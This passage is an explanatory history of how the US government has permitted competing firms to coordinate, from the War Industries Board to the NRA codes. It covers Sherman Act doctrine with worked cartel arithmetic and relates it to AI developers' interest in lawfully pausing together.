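# When governments let rivals cooperate: American precedents from 1917 to the present and their bearing on AI safety

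## What it means for a government to permit rivals to cooperate

American law normally forbids competing companies to agree on what they will charge or how much they will produce. Since 1917 the federal government has lifted or loosened that ban several times, during two world wars, the Depression and oil emergencies, so that rivals could act together under official supervision. Licensed coordination is joint action by competing firms that a government has permitted, by whatever legal means. The danger is that the firms become a cartel, a group of competitors that agrees on prices, output or market shares to raise its members' profits.

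The episodes begin with the War Industries Board of 1917 to 1919. The National Recovery Administration followed in 1933, but the Supreme Court struck down its industry codes. During the Second World War, the government set up a system of antitrust clearances and shared programmes for synthetic rubber, penicillin and aviation fuel. Oil companies sat on emergency committees in the 1950s and, in the 1970s, helped distribute scarce oil by administrative rule instead of by price. In 1975 Congress wrote new rules for supervising such arrangements.

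This history matters again in 2026 because leading AI developers want to know whether they may lawfully slow down together. OpenAI has put the question to Congress (Abdullahi, *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law*, 2026). The Trump administration has dismissed the companies' bid for an exemption as an attempt to protect their own position (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). A private lawsuit already accuses four developers of agreeing to slow down together (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

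### What the Sherman Act forbids

The ban dates from July 1890, when the U.S. Congress passed the *Sherman Act*. Section 1 outlaws every "contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy" that restrains trade among the states or with foreign nations. A violation was originally a misdemeanour with a fine of at most $5,000, as Collins shows in *The Sherman Act*, a comparison of the old and new texts for law students at Yale. It is now a felony. A corporation can be fined up to $100 million, and an individual can be fined up to $1 million, imprisoned for up to ten years, or both.

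Taken literally, Section 1 would outlaw much ordinary commerce, since every contract restrains someone. Courts therefore apply it only to unreasonable restraints, which they identify in two ways. Under the per se rule, a court condemns an agreement because of its type, without studying the industry or the parties' motives. Under the rule of reason, it weighs the agreement's effects on competition. Price fixing ordinarily falls under the per se rule, as do output restrictions, in which competitors agree to make, develop or sell less than they otherwise would. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about televised college football, that such agreements are so likely to harm competition that judges may presume the harm.

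A numerical example makes the presumption easier to accept. Suppose five firms each sell 100 tonnes of the same chemical a week at $10 a tonne. Each tonne costs $8 to make, and each tonne withheld from the market raises the price by two cents. The firms then agree to sell 80 tonnes each.

| Situation | Total tonnes | Price | Weekly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm sells 100 tonnes | 500 | $10.00 | $200 for each firm |
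| One firm cuts to 80 on its own | 480 | $10.40 | $192 for that firm |
| All five cut to 80 | 400 | $12.00 | $320 for each firm |
| All five agree to 80, but one secretly sells 100 | 420 | $11.60 | $360 for the cheat |

Profits rise by 60 per cent although no firm has built a better plant or found a cheaper process. Buyers pay $2 more on each of 400 tonnes, or $800 a week, and go without another 100 tonnes that they valued at more than the cost of making them. If demand follows the straight line assumed here, losing those tonnes costs buyers another $100. Buyers therefore lose $900, the five firms together gain $600, and the remaining $300 goes to no one. An agreement to charge $12 would have the same result, because buyers want only 400 tonnes at that price, so the law treats price and output agreements alike.

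The table also shows why a cartel needs both an agreement and some policing. A firm that cuts output alone loses money, and once all the firms have promised to cut, each can earn more by breaking its promise. The trial judge in the football case called the college association a "classic cartel" partly because it had a system for punishing members who exceeded their quotas.

The rule of reason gives the firms a chance to justify their agreement. The Supreme Court applied it to the colleges' television plan because a sports league cannot exist unless its members agree on rules, but still struck the plan down. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Alston* recounts that the Court, in a later college sports case, described this analysis as a fact-specific study of market power and a restraint's actual effect on competition.

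The name "rule of reason" is misleading, because courts applying the rule consider only reasons related to competition. A society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes this passage to show how weak a defence safety is. Winning a war or putting people back to work would presumably be no better a defence. Firms that want to restrain competition for such purposes therefore need permission from another source.

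### Producing more and producing less

The law is more lenient when rivals cooperate to produce more. In the football case, the Supreme Court cited an earlier ruling that a joint selling arrangement may be efficient enough to raise the sellers' total output, and so help competition. Congress made the same distinction in the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The statute requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the plaintiff's actual loss, but it expressly excludes agreements that restrict output, as Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*. A court needs only a quick look to condemn agreements that "obviously threaten to reduce output and raise prices", according to the law firm O'Melveny's summary of the Court's 2021 college sports decision.

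Suppose the five chemical firms pool their patents, cutting the cost of a tonne from $8 to $5, and each raises its output to 120 tonnes. Together they now sell 600 tonnes at $8 a tonne. Each firm earns $360 instead of $200, and buyers pay $2 less per tonne. But the firms could have earned $500 each by using the same cheaper process and holding output at 100 tonnes each, which would have kept the price at $10. Firms that cooperate to expand output are still tempted to restrict it, and the temptation may even be stronger than before.

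An official who lets rivals expand output can check the result by counting the tonnes. A cut is harder to supervise, because one made for the public's benefit and one made for the firms' profit can look identical in the production figures. Many real programmes are neither simple expansions nor simple cuts. A war agency that wants more shells may need to order fewer cars, and a committee that shares out scarce oil may leave the total unchanged while deciding which companies get to sell it.

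### Four forms of permission

The value of permission depends on which lawsuits it stops, and rivals who cooperate can be sued by the federal government, private plaintiffs and the states. The Justice Department can prosecute or ask a court to halt the conduct, and it shares federal enforcement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Private plaintiffs, typically customers, can sue for three times their loss. In the chemical example, customers overcharged by $800 a week could claim $2,400 for each week, four times what the cartel earned from the overcharge. State attorneys general can also sue, and a federal decision to be lenient does not bind them.

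**Informal encouragement** is the weakest form of permission. An official urges the firms to cooperate and perhaps sits in on their meetings, but signs nothing. This gives the firms no protection in court. Oil companies on trial for price fixing offered to prove that federal officials had encouraged and acquiesced in their buying programmes. The judge excluded much of that evidence, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that decision in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940). The Court added that any exception for price fixing had to come from Congress.

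Official favour can still help a company outside court, because prosecutors choose which cases to bring. O'Keefe's *How Will National Security Considerations Affect Antitrust Decisions in AI?* collects twelve episodes in which national security influenced American antitrust enforcement, and finds that presidents played an important part in settling conflicts between the two. But companies can't rely much on such favour. In one of the twelve episodes, the government suspended its case against the United Fruit Company for foreign policy reasons, then resumed it in the 1950s when foreign policy favoured prosecution.

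**A clearance letter** is a written statement by the Justice Department that it does not intend to prosecute a described plan. The current version is the business review letter. Under the Department's *Antitrust Division Business Review Procedure*, the firms must disclose everything relevant, and only those that joined in the request may rely on the answer. They may not rely on oral assurances. The letter states the Antitrust Division's intentions only as of its date, so the Division can still sue later, although it says it has never brought a criminal case after full disclosure. For joint ventures and exchanges of information, the Department's *What Is A Business Review?* sets a target of sixty to ninety days for the review, but only if the firms submit a long list of documents at the start.

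Such a letter gives firms substantial assurance about criminal charges, some about federal civil suits, and none about suits by private plaintiffs or states. A policy statement from the enforcement agencies also leaves firms exposed to private and state suits, and companies know this. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law should not stop firms from warning each other about cyberattacks. Enough doubt remained that Congress legislated on the matter in December 2015, as Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) recounts.

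That law is an example of **statutory immunity**, protection from antitrust liability that Congress grants, usually on conditions. It provides that private companies do not violate the antitrust laws when they share certain information for cybersecurity purposes. Such immunity can protect firms from prosecutors and private plaintiffs, and also from the states if Congress chooses to displace state law. The extent of the protection depends on the statute's wording. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, companies can enter a voluntary agreement, which the government approves and which gives them a defence in antitrust suits. A defence is weaker than a bar on suing because the plaintiff can still bring the case, and the firm must then show that it kept within the agreement. The federal regulations in the eCFR also refer to the Attorney General's approval as a prerequisite for such agreements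 where a statute requires it, so the antitrust check comes before the cooperation starts.

**A binding government order** is the strongest form because it removes the agreement that Section 1 forbids. A firm that obeys a legal command has not conspired with its rivals, even if they all obey the same command. Felstead makes this point about a possible statute requiring AI developers to stop at specified danger thresholds, and it also holds for a wartime production order. A valid federal order protects every firm it covers from all three kinds of plaintiff. It also binds firms that would have refused to cooperate, which permission alone cannot do. But the order protects only the conduct it commands. If five firms obey an order to cut output and then agree on prices among themselves, the price agreement is still a conspiracy. The protection also depends on the legal authority behind the order,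 and industries lost it in 1935 when the codes that bound them were struck down.

### The trouble with meetings

An order therefore gives the strongest protection. Governments have still relied heavily on the weaker forms, largely because officials seldom know enough to write a good order on their own. The firms know which plants can switch products, what stocks they hold, and how long a new furnace takes to build. Officials also need the firms' consent, or at least their willing effort, because a reluctant company can comply slowly and badly. The obvious way to get both knowledge and consent is to call the industry together.

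At that meeting, however, each firm tells the official in front of its competitors how much it can make and what that costs. A cartel needs these figures to set quotas and catch the member that secretly sells 100 tonnes. For this reason, when firms seek clearance to exchange information, the Justice Department asks what safeguards will keep each company's data from its competitors. An official can reduce the risk by collecting figures from each firm separately and showing the industry only the totals. This takes longer, though, and totals are not enough to solve some problems, such as deciding whose plant should make what.

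Firms can also cooperate without bargaining openly. Kirat and Marty's *From the First World War to the National Recovery Administration (1917-1935)* describes the dinners that Elbert Gary, the head of US Steel, held for steel executives in the years before the First World War. Each guest announced his own company's plans. The guests discussed nothing and promised nothing, and they had no means of punishing a firm that changed its plans. The announcements still gave this small circle of men, who shared the same values, a common reference point. The Supreme Court did not rule on the practice until 1920.

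Louis Brandeis, the lawyer and later Supreme Court justice, argued that letting competitors share prices and costs openly would help small firms most, because large ones already knew the market. He thought it could also prevent ruinous price wars, and the mergers that followed them, while leaving each firm free to set its own terms. Many American economists of the time went further and thought coordination among large companies was more efficient than competition. Theodore Roosevelt campaigned for president in 1912 on a plan to accept big combinations and have a strong federal agency supervise them. He lost, and Congress strengthened the antitrust laws in 1914. But the argument was far from settled, and Gary was still running US Steel, when the United States went to war in April 1917 and needed a great deal of steel.

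## The War Industries Board, 1917–1919

The War Industries Board organised American factories for the First World War. It decided which orders factories should fill first, shared out scarce materials and bargained with whole industries over prices. President Woodrow Wilson's administration created it in July 1917, three months after the country entered the war, and closed it in December 1918.

The government had to buy in markets that the war had already transformed. American exports to Europe had nearly tripled, from $1.47 billion in the year to June 1914 to $4.31 billion in the year to June 1917. *Government Control Over Prices*, an official history (Garrett, Lubin and Stewart, 1920), records that steel plates rose from $4.33 per hundred pounds in March 1917 to $9 in July, about eight times their prewar price. The army and navy made matters worse by competing with each other for the same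 goods.

### Power without a statute

Congress never passed a law creating the Board. Its parent body, the Council of National Defense, consisted of six cabinet secretaries, and a 1916 army spending act allowed it to investigate industry and make recommendations. Officials justified the Board under a clause in the act about creating "relations" that would let the country mobilise its resources quickly. In March 1918 Wilson made the financier Bernard Baruch chairman and set out the Board's duties in a letter. That May he separated the Board from the Council but gave it no new powers.

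Other agencies did have the power to compel firms. Congress had allowed the government to requisition materials for the navy and shipbuilding, and to take over transport. The Board could ask those agencies to use their powers, though it seldom needed to. Garrett and colleagues found that firms accepted nearly all the Board's instructions without asking about their legal basis, and attributed this to wartime patriotism.

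The Board also had practical leverage through its priority system, which rated orders by urgency. Suppliers filled the most urgent orders first, so a company that refused war work could lose the materials it needed for everything else it made, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. But cutting off a large steelmaker would also have hurt the army, so Baruch had to negotiate with the biggest industries.

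Dozens of commodity sections did the daily work, each for a product such as wool, tin or machine tools. The head of a section was typically a dollar-a-year man, an executive lent to the government for nominal pay while his company kept paying him. Officials from the army, navy and other buyers sat with him, and he dealt with a war service committee that represented the firms in the industry. When departments sent orders, he consulted the committee about who could fill them, and if supplies were short he decided who got what. During the war the Board cleared 29,000 requests for immediate purchases and refused only about 5 per cent of those it received.

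Under this arrangement, people from the same trade represented both the government and industry. To limit the conflict of interest, the Board's founding statement had barred industry committees from arranging purchases. This stopped sellers from placing orders with themselves, but it did little about the conflict facing a section chief who might soon return to his old company.

Wilson did not give Baruch sole control of prices. In March 1918 he set up a separate Price Fixing Committee under Robert Brookings, a businessman. Cuff and Urofsky (1970), in *The Steel Industry and Price-Fixing During World War I*, list among the Committee's members an economist, a labour representative and a commissioner from the FTC, which investigated companies' costs. In practice, section chiefs often settled prices informally with the trade. The government had fixed the prices of coal and steel before the Committee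 first met.

### A coal agreement that lasted two days

In June 1917 American mines were producing 23 per cent more soft coal than before the war, but the railways could not carry it fast enough, and the price had nearly tripled. The Council of National Defense had a coal production committee under Francis Peabody, himself a coal operator. In the last week of June it called about 400 producers to a three-day conference in Washington.

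Franklin Lane, the Secretary of the Interior, urged them to cut prices. On 28 June they agreed to charge no more than $3 a ton for unsorted coal and $3.50 for the larger household sizes, and offered the government a further 50 cents off. The average price at the time was $3.77. Lane told them as they left that no such gathering had ever taken place in the United States, or perhaps anywhere.

The new prices were to start on 1 July. On 30 June Newton Baker, Secretary of War and president of the Council, repudiated them. He wrote that neither the Council nor its committee had any legal power to fix prices, and that the attendance of Federal Trade Commission members did not give them that power. He also called $3 an "exorbitant, unjust, and oppressive price". The operators no longer knew whether the agreement bound anyone. According to Peabody, customers now expected lower prices and had almost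 stopped buying coal to store for the winter. The operators had relied on informal encouragement, the weakest form of permission, and Baker withdrew it before anyone could sue them.

Several states began planning to act on their own, and a committee of Illinois's defence council recommended seizing the state's mines. In August Congress gave the President explicit power to fix coal prices. Violators risked a $5,000 fine or two years in prison, and the President could take over the business of any producer who disobeyed. Wilson set prices for soft coal on 21 August, including $2 a ton for unsorted coal from Pennsylvania, a dollar less than the operators had agreed to in June.

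A new Fuel Administration soon revised these prices, mostly upwards. It added 45 cents a ton in most districts that autumn and replaced many statewide prices with local ones based on the cost of mining. Ohio eventually had 24 districts, with prices from $1.90 to $3.75.

The law brought down the extreme prices on the open market, but most coal sold under contract for much less. For that coal, control brought a few months of lower prices and then a record high. Garrett and colleagues estimate that producers received an average of $2.44 a ton in May 1917, $2.12 in October and $2.75 the following May.

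### How the steelmakers named their price

The steel industry was much easier to bring together. Three companies made close to two-thirds of the output, and Elbert Gary, the host of the prewar dinners, spoke for nearly the whole industry. No statute let the Board fix steel prices, but on 18 September 1917 it agreed to take control of the plants if the steelmakers refused to cooperate. It cared most about output. One adviser had warned that orders already in sight for steel plates, which the shipyards needed, would keep the mills fully occupied for two years.

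On the morning of 21 September, 65 steel executives met the Board in Washington. The Board asked what prices they thought proper, then adjourned until four so that the executives could discuss the question among themselves. When the meeting resumed, the industry's committees proposed prices for each material in turn. The ore committee wanted to keep the existing price of $5.05 a ton, which included about a dollar of profit, more than the average of earlier years. The coke committee asked for $6.50, but Gary said $6 would be enough. The pig iron committee proposed $35, at which it thought nine-tenths of the country's blast furnaces could make money, but it considered $30 fair if coke cost $6.

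The Board's members then left the room so the steelmakers could decide what to suggest. Gary and two colleagues came out with a list of acceptable prices. Three days later Wilson announced prices close to those the industry's committees had proposed.

| Product | Average, 1911–1914 | July 1917 | Fixed in September 1917 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron ore, per ton | $3.15 | $5.05 | $5.05 |
| Pig iron, per ton | $14.90 | $52.50 | $33.00 |
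| Steel bars, per 100 pounds | $1.31 | $4.50 | $2.90 |
| Steel plates, per 100 pounds | $1.32 | $9.00 | $3.25 |

In return the steelmakers promised to keep production at its maximum and not to cut wages. They would also charge the public and the Allies the same prices they charged the American government.

The reductions were smaller than they looked. The Board announced that it had cut the price of pig iron from $58 to $33, but a standard grade was already selling for $42 the day before the meeting. Many customers had never paid the peak prices, because they were buying under older contracts.

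Pig iron also shows how a single price can produce large profits. Samuel Vauclain, the head of the Board's production committee, had advised that every blast furnace in the country could earn a fair profit at $30 once ore and coke were under control. He would have allowed a higher price for six months, while furnaces used up materials they had bought at high prices. But the price was $33 throughout 1918, according to Garrett and colleagues' table.

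If one furnace makes iron for $29 a ton and another for $21, a price of $33 earns the first $4 a ton and the second $12. The government wanted the output of both, so any price increase meant to keep the high-cost furnace running also went to the low-cost one. Companies that owned every stage of production profited even more. Three of the Board's steel experts accepted that a firm with its own ore, coke and furnaces must receive a profit on each process, whereas a mill that bought its iron at $33 earned a profit only on the steel.

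Cuff and Urofsky report from a 1925 Federal Trade Commission study that US Steel earned more than half a billion dollars after tax during the war years. Its return on investment averaged over 15 per cent, above the 12 per cent limit officials had proposed, and Bethlehem and the other companies averaged 24 per cent. Fixed prices can't explain all of this. According to Time's *U.S. At War*, US Steel's earnings rose from 5.2 per cent of invested capital in 1915 to 24.9 per cent in 1917, and steel prices were uncontrolled for most of 1917. Differences in costs don't fully explain the returns either, since a rival steelmaker thought US Steel had the lowest costs of any producer, yet its average return was lower than the others'. A rate of return also depends on how a company values its plant.

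One good argument for the single price, as Kirat and Marty point out, was that a firm that lowered its costs kept the savings, while a contract that pays cost plus a percentage rewards waste. Officials expected an excess-profits tax to recover the extra profits of low-cost firms, and in 1918 Congress set rates as high as 70 per cent. But the government had little experience of collecting such a tax, and companies' accounts were in chaos. Coal pricing showed another way to limit these profits, because each district had a price related to its own costs. A single Ohio price high enough for the most expensive district would have given the cheapest an extra $1.85 a ton.

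The government fixed the basic prices and left the rest to the industry. The American Iron and Steel Institute, the steelmakers' trade association, worked out thousands of related prices and printed them in a 150-page list. In peacetime, rivals who agreed on such a list would have risked prosecution. Some of the maximum prices required little sacrifice from the steelmakers. In November 1917 the government and the industry set tin plate at $7.75 a box, although the market price had not gone above $7.50 that year.

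### Antitrust cases on hold

The government dealt with that risk mainly by not prosecuting. It suspended most of its major antitrust cases until the war was over (Banks, 2021, *Competition policy during pandemics*). Wilson thought it unfair to demand huge orders that firms could fill only by cooperating and then enforce antitrust law strictly against them. Attorney General Thomas Gregory said he wanted companies to have "no excuse" for holding back. The government's case against US Steel did not end until 1920, so Gary negotiated the nation's steel prices while his company was a defendant.

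The Justice Department could revive a postponed case as soon as the fighting stopped, and private plaintiffs could still sue. Many firms remained wary of working together even during the war, because the public and the government had long been suspicious of trusts.

### What the Board achieved, and who was in charge

The overall mobilisation was fast. Rockoff (2004) estimates in *Until It's Over, Over There* that the war took a fifth or more of the nation's resources in 1918, when the armed forces reached 2.9 million. By the end of the war, American factories were producing aircraft engines at a rate of nearly 50,000 a year.

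Much of the equipment arrived too late. According to the War Department's statistical summary of 1919, the American forces in France had about 3,500 artillery pieces, of which fewer than 500 came from American factories. The Board also did not open a division to collect forecasts of military needs until April 1918, and most of the forecasts came in that autumn, a few weeks before the armistice.

Rockoff concludes that high prices and profits did the most to convert the economy to war production, and that the priority system probably came too late to matter much. The timing supports him. Private employers outside farming added 2.5 million workers between 1914 and 1916, while the country was neutral, and only 790,000 in the next two years. Garrett and colleagues report that annual pig iron production rose from 23.3 million tons to 39.4 million, then slipped to 38.6 million in the last year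 they cover. The steelmakers roughly kept their promise to maintain maximum output, but the growth had come earlier. Baruch ran war production for only the last eight months of the war, and an article on the economics site VoxEU argues that his contribution is almost impossible to separate from projects that others had begun.

Historians have also argued about how much control government and business had over each other. Robert Cuff described the Board as an improvised and rather fragile body that had to bargain for cooperation. Robert Himmelberg stressed how business leaders used wartime cooperation to press for weaker antitrust laws. Paul Koistinen argued that industry, the military and the civilian government had become so entangled that they were hard to tell apart. Robert Higgs was more worried about the state, whose emergency powers set precedents that outlasted the emergency.

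The steel negotiations fit Cuff's account best. The threat of a takeover helped bring the companies to Washington, and they accepted prices far below the summer's peak. But they also proposed those prices, and nobody from the government drew up the 150-page list. Cuff and Urofsky add that price control worked smoothly in steel because the firms had followed US Steel's prices for years. If that is generally true, the industries easiest to supervise are the ones that already behave most like cartels.

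### The attempt to keep it going

Two days after the armistice of 11 November 1918, a committee of steelmakers met the Board to discuss how to stabilise the industry. Companies had built new plant for the war and feared that prices would collapse. Baruch asked for the Board to continue until the peace treaty, but Wilson refused. In December Baruch, with the support of the main business associations, proposed antitrust immunity for agreements to stabilise prices, and Wilson refused that too.

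In February 1919 William Redfield, the Secretary of Commerce, tried again with a new body, the Industrial Board. It was meant to persuade industries to agree on lower prices, so that customers waiting for prices to fall would resume buying. But an agreed price below the wartime level could still be higher than competition would soon have produced, and agreeing to charge it was still price fixing.

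The Railroad Administration, which ran the railways and bought a great deal of steel, regarded the scheme as a way for steelmakers to raise prices, and the Treasury Secretary also objected. The Industrial Board could not overcome the conflict with the antitrust laws and closed within months. The government had wanted steel at almost any price during the war, but it no longer had much reason to help the sellers agree now that it wanted cheap steel.

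One wartime arrangement, a pool of aircraft patents, lasted much longer. In 1917 the Wright-Martin and Curtiss companies held patents that other aircraft makers could hardly avoid infringing. With the government's encouragement, the manufacturers formed an association and licensed their patents to one another. Members at first paid $200 for each aircraft they built, and most of the money went to Wright-Martin and Curtiss. The Attorney General advised that the pool did not break the antitrust laws.

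The pool removed an obstacle to building aircraft, and any manufacturer could join. However, members also had to share later inventions, and a company has less reason to invest in a better design if its rivals can automatically use it. The Justice Department sued in 1972, and a consent decree ended the pool in 1975, 57 years after the end of the emergency that had justified it.

### From trade associations to the Swope Plan

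Many executives came out of the war convinced that cooperation worked better than competition. During the 1920s they pursued cooperation through trade associations, which collected data on members' prices, costs and output and sent the results back to them. Herbert Hoover, who had run the wartime Food Administration, encouraged this as Secretary of Commerce from 1921 to 1928. He believed better information would reduce waste and soften booms and slumps.

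The Supreme Court was more suspicious, and in 1921 it condemned an exchange of information among hardwood producers, reasoning that genuine competitors would not normally reveal such information to each other. Louis Brandeis, by then a justice, dissented, arguing that the firms were mostly small, that together they had less than 30 per cent of the market, and that nobody forced them to follow a common policy. From 1925 the Court was more tolerant.

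But information alone could not hold prices up when demand collapsed after 1929. Trade associations could not compel members to follow a common policy, and outside firms could undercut their members. In 1931 Gerard Swope, the head of General Electric, proposed that trade associations coordinate production and prices under federal supervision, with immunity from antitrust suits. Their rules would legally bind every company in the industry.

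Hoover, now President, rejected the plan. He had always wanted cooperation to be voluntary, and he thought compulsion would create government-backed cartels. Franklin Roosevelt, who succeeded him in March 1933, took up much the same idea within months. He chose Hugh Johnson, the army's former representative on the War Industries Board, to run the new National Recovery Administration.

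## The National Recovery Administration: how the codes were written and enforced

The National Industrial Recovery Act, which Roosevelt signed on 16 June 1933, suspended the antitrust laws for industries that wrote codes of fair competition. Each code set rules on wages, hours and trade practices, and bound every firm in the industry once the President approved it. Hugh Johnson's National Recovery Administration (NRA) reviewed the drafts and enforced the finished codes. Jason Taylor's *Buy Now! Buy Here!* counts around 550 codes by May 1935, when the Supreme Court ended the programme.

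The Act let businesses make agreements that would otherwise have been illegal, and the government would punish firms that broke them. In return, every code had to set minimum wages and maximum hours and recognise workers' right to bargain collectively. Supporters blamed the Depression on cut-throat competition. They thought better-paid workers would buy more goods and so create more jobs, but higher wages also made hiring more expensive.

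Cotton manufacturers obtained the first code in July, and it banned child labour in their mills. Roosevelt (1933), in his *Statement on Approving the First N.R.A. Code*, explained that employers could now do by agreement what "none of them could do separately and live in competition". A mill that stopped hiring children on its own would have had higher costs than its rivals. But a firm also suffers if it raises its prices on its own, so the same reasoning can justify a cartel.

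Under the Act, the President could approve a code only if he found that the association behind it represented the industry and that the code would not promote monopoly or oppress small firms. *An Anatomy of a Cartel* (Taylor and Klein, 2008) concludes that many codes promoted monopoly anyway.

Approval also bound outsiders, who had undercut the trade associations of the 1920s. About 23 per cent of the cotton industry had not accepted its code when Roosevelt signed it, and TIME's *One Month; One Code* reported that these firms had about a week to agree or be forced in. The Senate Finance Committee also let the President bar imports that competed unfairly with an industry under a code. Violators risked a $500 fine, six months in prison or both, and each day was a separate offence.

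### A code for pencils

*Cartels or Fair Competition?* examines the code for wooden pencils, which Taylor picked at random from several hundred. The Lead Pencil Institute, the makers' trade association, submitted a draft on 23 August 1933. Its members were using only 35 per cent of their capacity, which the Institute blamed on cheap, poor-quality pencils.

The draft would have given each plant a maximum share of the industry's sales and given new plants no share. No firm could have expanded until the industry had run at 80 per cent of capacity for six months, which would have required output to more than double. The Institute's accountants would have audited every maker each quarter to catch cheats. The draft would also have barred makers from bidding for each other's workers.

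An NRA deputy administrator had to check whether such a draft was fair to small firms, large firms, workers and consumers. After a public hearing in November, the agency's lawyers and researchers negotiated changes with the industry. Johnson approved the revised draft on 17 February 1934, nearly six months after the Institute submitted its draft.

The National Recovery Administration's *Code of Fair Competition for the Wood Cased Lead Pencil Manufacturing Industry* (1934) no longer contained the sales quotas or the limits on expansion. Johnson also suspended nine clauses for further study. One would have let manufacturers set the price shops charged for their pencils, and another would have limited the discounts for dealers who stocked foreign pencils that did not meet the industry's standards.

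The code still controlled prices. For pencils that retailed at five cents or less, no maker could charge less than "the fair minimum price thereof as ascertained by the Code Authority", subject to Johnson's approval. Every maker had to file a price list and could not sell below it. Other clauses banned smaller ways of attracting customers. Makers could not print the inside pages of their catalogues in colour, exhibit at dealers' conventions, or get round the minimum price by rounding down a fraction of a cent. Johnson told Roosevelt that pencil makers would now compete more on quality than on price, and that consumers would benefit.

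He did obtain one safeguard for them. He approved the marketing rules on the condition that pencils remain available at the customary prices, such as one cent each or three for five cents, and the makers agreed to let him inspect their books. This protected people who bought pencils in shops, but it protected the shops less, because a maker could charge a dealer more for a pencil that still sold for a cent.

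Workers gained less from the wage clause than it might appear. The minimum was 36 cents an hour for men and 32.5 cents for women, with a lower rate in Tennessee, but the industry's average in 1931 had already been 40.2 cents. Limiting the work week to 40 hours mattered more. The NRA estimated that the limit would create 564 jobs in an industry that had employed 3,756 wage earners in 1929.

The code authority, the body that administered the code, had seven voting members, all chosen by the industry. Johnson could add up to three nonvoting members. Each maker submitted monthly figures on production, orders, stocks and prices under a secret name, and the authority could not show one firm's figures to another. This gave real but limited protection against collusion, because interested parties could still inspect the price lists.

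### How a code limited competition

In his study of the pencil industry, Taylor counts 677 codes, evidently including some supplementary ones. At least 560 of the 677 had a rule about prices. The simplest rules set a minimum price or banned sales below cost. The fishing tackle code, for example, forbade manufacturers to sell below their "reasonable cost of production and distribution".

The effect of a ban on selling below cost depends on whose cost sets the minimum price. Suppose one firm makes a fishing reel for $2 and another makes the same reel for $3. The first firm can charge $2.25 and win customers if its minimum is its own cost, but not if the minimum is the average cost of $2.50. Under the average-cost rule, buyers lose much of the benefit of the first firm's cheaper methods.

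Open price filing, the most common device, appeared in 451 codes. A firm had to send its prices to the code authority, and many codes also required it to give notice before changing them. This waiting period let rivals match a price cut before the first firm had sold anything at the new price. In the example of the five chemical firms, a firm that secretly broke the agreement earned $360 a week instead of $320. If its rivals had known in advance and all five had gone back to full production, it would have earned only $200. The pencil makers' price lists took effect as soon as they were filed, so a pencil maker that cut its prices had at least a short head start.

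Other codes restricted production, 91 of them directly. The cotton code generally limited machinery to two 40-hour shifts a week. A mill that had been running three such shifts would lose a third of its machine time, even if it could sell everything it made. The industry's own committee served as the code authority and could recommend extending the limit. An amendment to the *Code of Fair Competition for the Cotton Textile Industry* (1934) applied the limit to mills' machinery for finishing wide sheeting.

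The steel code barred companies from starting to build new blast furnaces or steelmaking capacity. So much plant was already idle that the ban probably changed little at first, but it protected existing companies from anyone who wanted to build a better mill. Not every clause restrained competition; the handkerchief code stopped makers from describing a cheaper kind of hem as hand-rolled, which helped buyers know what they were getting.

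### Who checked the industries

In principle, several people examined a draft code before it became law. Taylor's history of the Blue Eagle describes a panel with a deputy administrator, two NRA lawyers, and representatives of industry, labour and consumers. The Consumers' Advisory Board, which represented buyers within the agency, could comment on drafts but not block them.

More than 700 applications arrived in the first six weeks. Taylor and Klein report that officials did not have time to review every clause, so the early codes came closest to what an unrestricted cartel would have wanted. Industries also knew far more about their own business than the reviewers did. The American Iron and Steel Institute, which had printed the wartime price list, submitted the steel code. The *Code of Fair Competition for the Iron and Steel Industry*, which the National Recovery Administration published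 in 1933, records that the signers owned 90 per cent of the country's capacity.

The government also gave up a source of leverage over the cotton industry. Roosevelt had first approved the industry's code for only four months, so that manufacturers would have to ask for a renewal. They asked him to drop the time limit instead, and he agreed in *Executive Order 6206-A* (Roosevelt, 1933) on 16 July, a day before the code took effect.

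### The Darrow board

By early 1934 small manufacturers were complaining that the codes favoured their larger competitors. Johnson and Senator Gerald Nye, a leading critic of the codes, agreed to set up an independent review, and Johnson nominated Clarence Darrow, the country's most famous trial lawyer, to lead it. Hannon (2010) recounts in *Clarence Darrow and the National Recovery Review Board* that Johnson expected Darrow to report to him, explaining, "I am the big cheese here," but Darrow went to the President instead.

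*Executive Order 6632* (Roosevelt, 1934) gave the board access to the NRA's records and required it to report whether the codes promoted monopoly or oppressed small firms. The board could recommend changes but not make them. In less than four months, on a budget of $50,000, it held 57 public hearings, reviewed 3,375 complaints and investigated 34 codes.

It concluded that in virtually all of these industries the code had helped the most powerful companies take control or extend the control they already had. Small manufacturers complained mainly about minimum prices, which reflected what larger firms charged. Many small firms could win orders only by charging less. In April 1934 a New Jersey court fined a tailor, Jacob Maged, $100 and sentenced him to 30 days in jail, of which he served three. He had charged 35 cents to press a suit when the code required 40.

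Roosevelt held back the board's first report for 17 days while Johnson wrote a reply. Johnson called the report "superficial, intemperate, and inaccurate". He complained that the board had judged codes after a few hours of one-sided testimony, when his staff had spent days and weeks negotiating them. He also said the board had failed to identify specific monopolistic practices, and he urged Roosevelt to abolish it.

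Some of this criticism also came from inside the board. John Sinclair, a banker, refused to sign the report because the board had not hired experts in economics or code law and had heard mostly from one side. Darrow's general counsel replied that Darrow had notified the code authorities of hearings and let them cross-examine witnesses. Darrow made matters worse by signing a separate statement that called for socialised ownership of industry.

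The Brookings Institution judged in 1935 that the board was poorly equipped to gather and analyse evidence, but that it had done an important service by keeping the codes' problems in public view. That seems fair. A board that hears mainly from people with complaints can't tell how common the harm is. But the board's explanation of the harm makes sense, because minimum prices do the most harm to sellers who attract customers mainly by charging less. Roosevelt abolished the board on 30 June 1934.

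### The Blue Eagle

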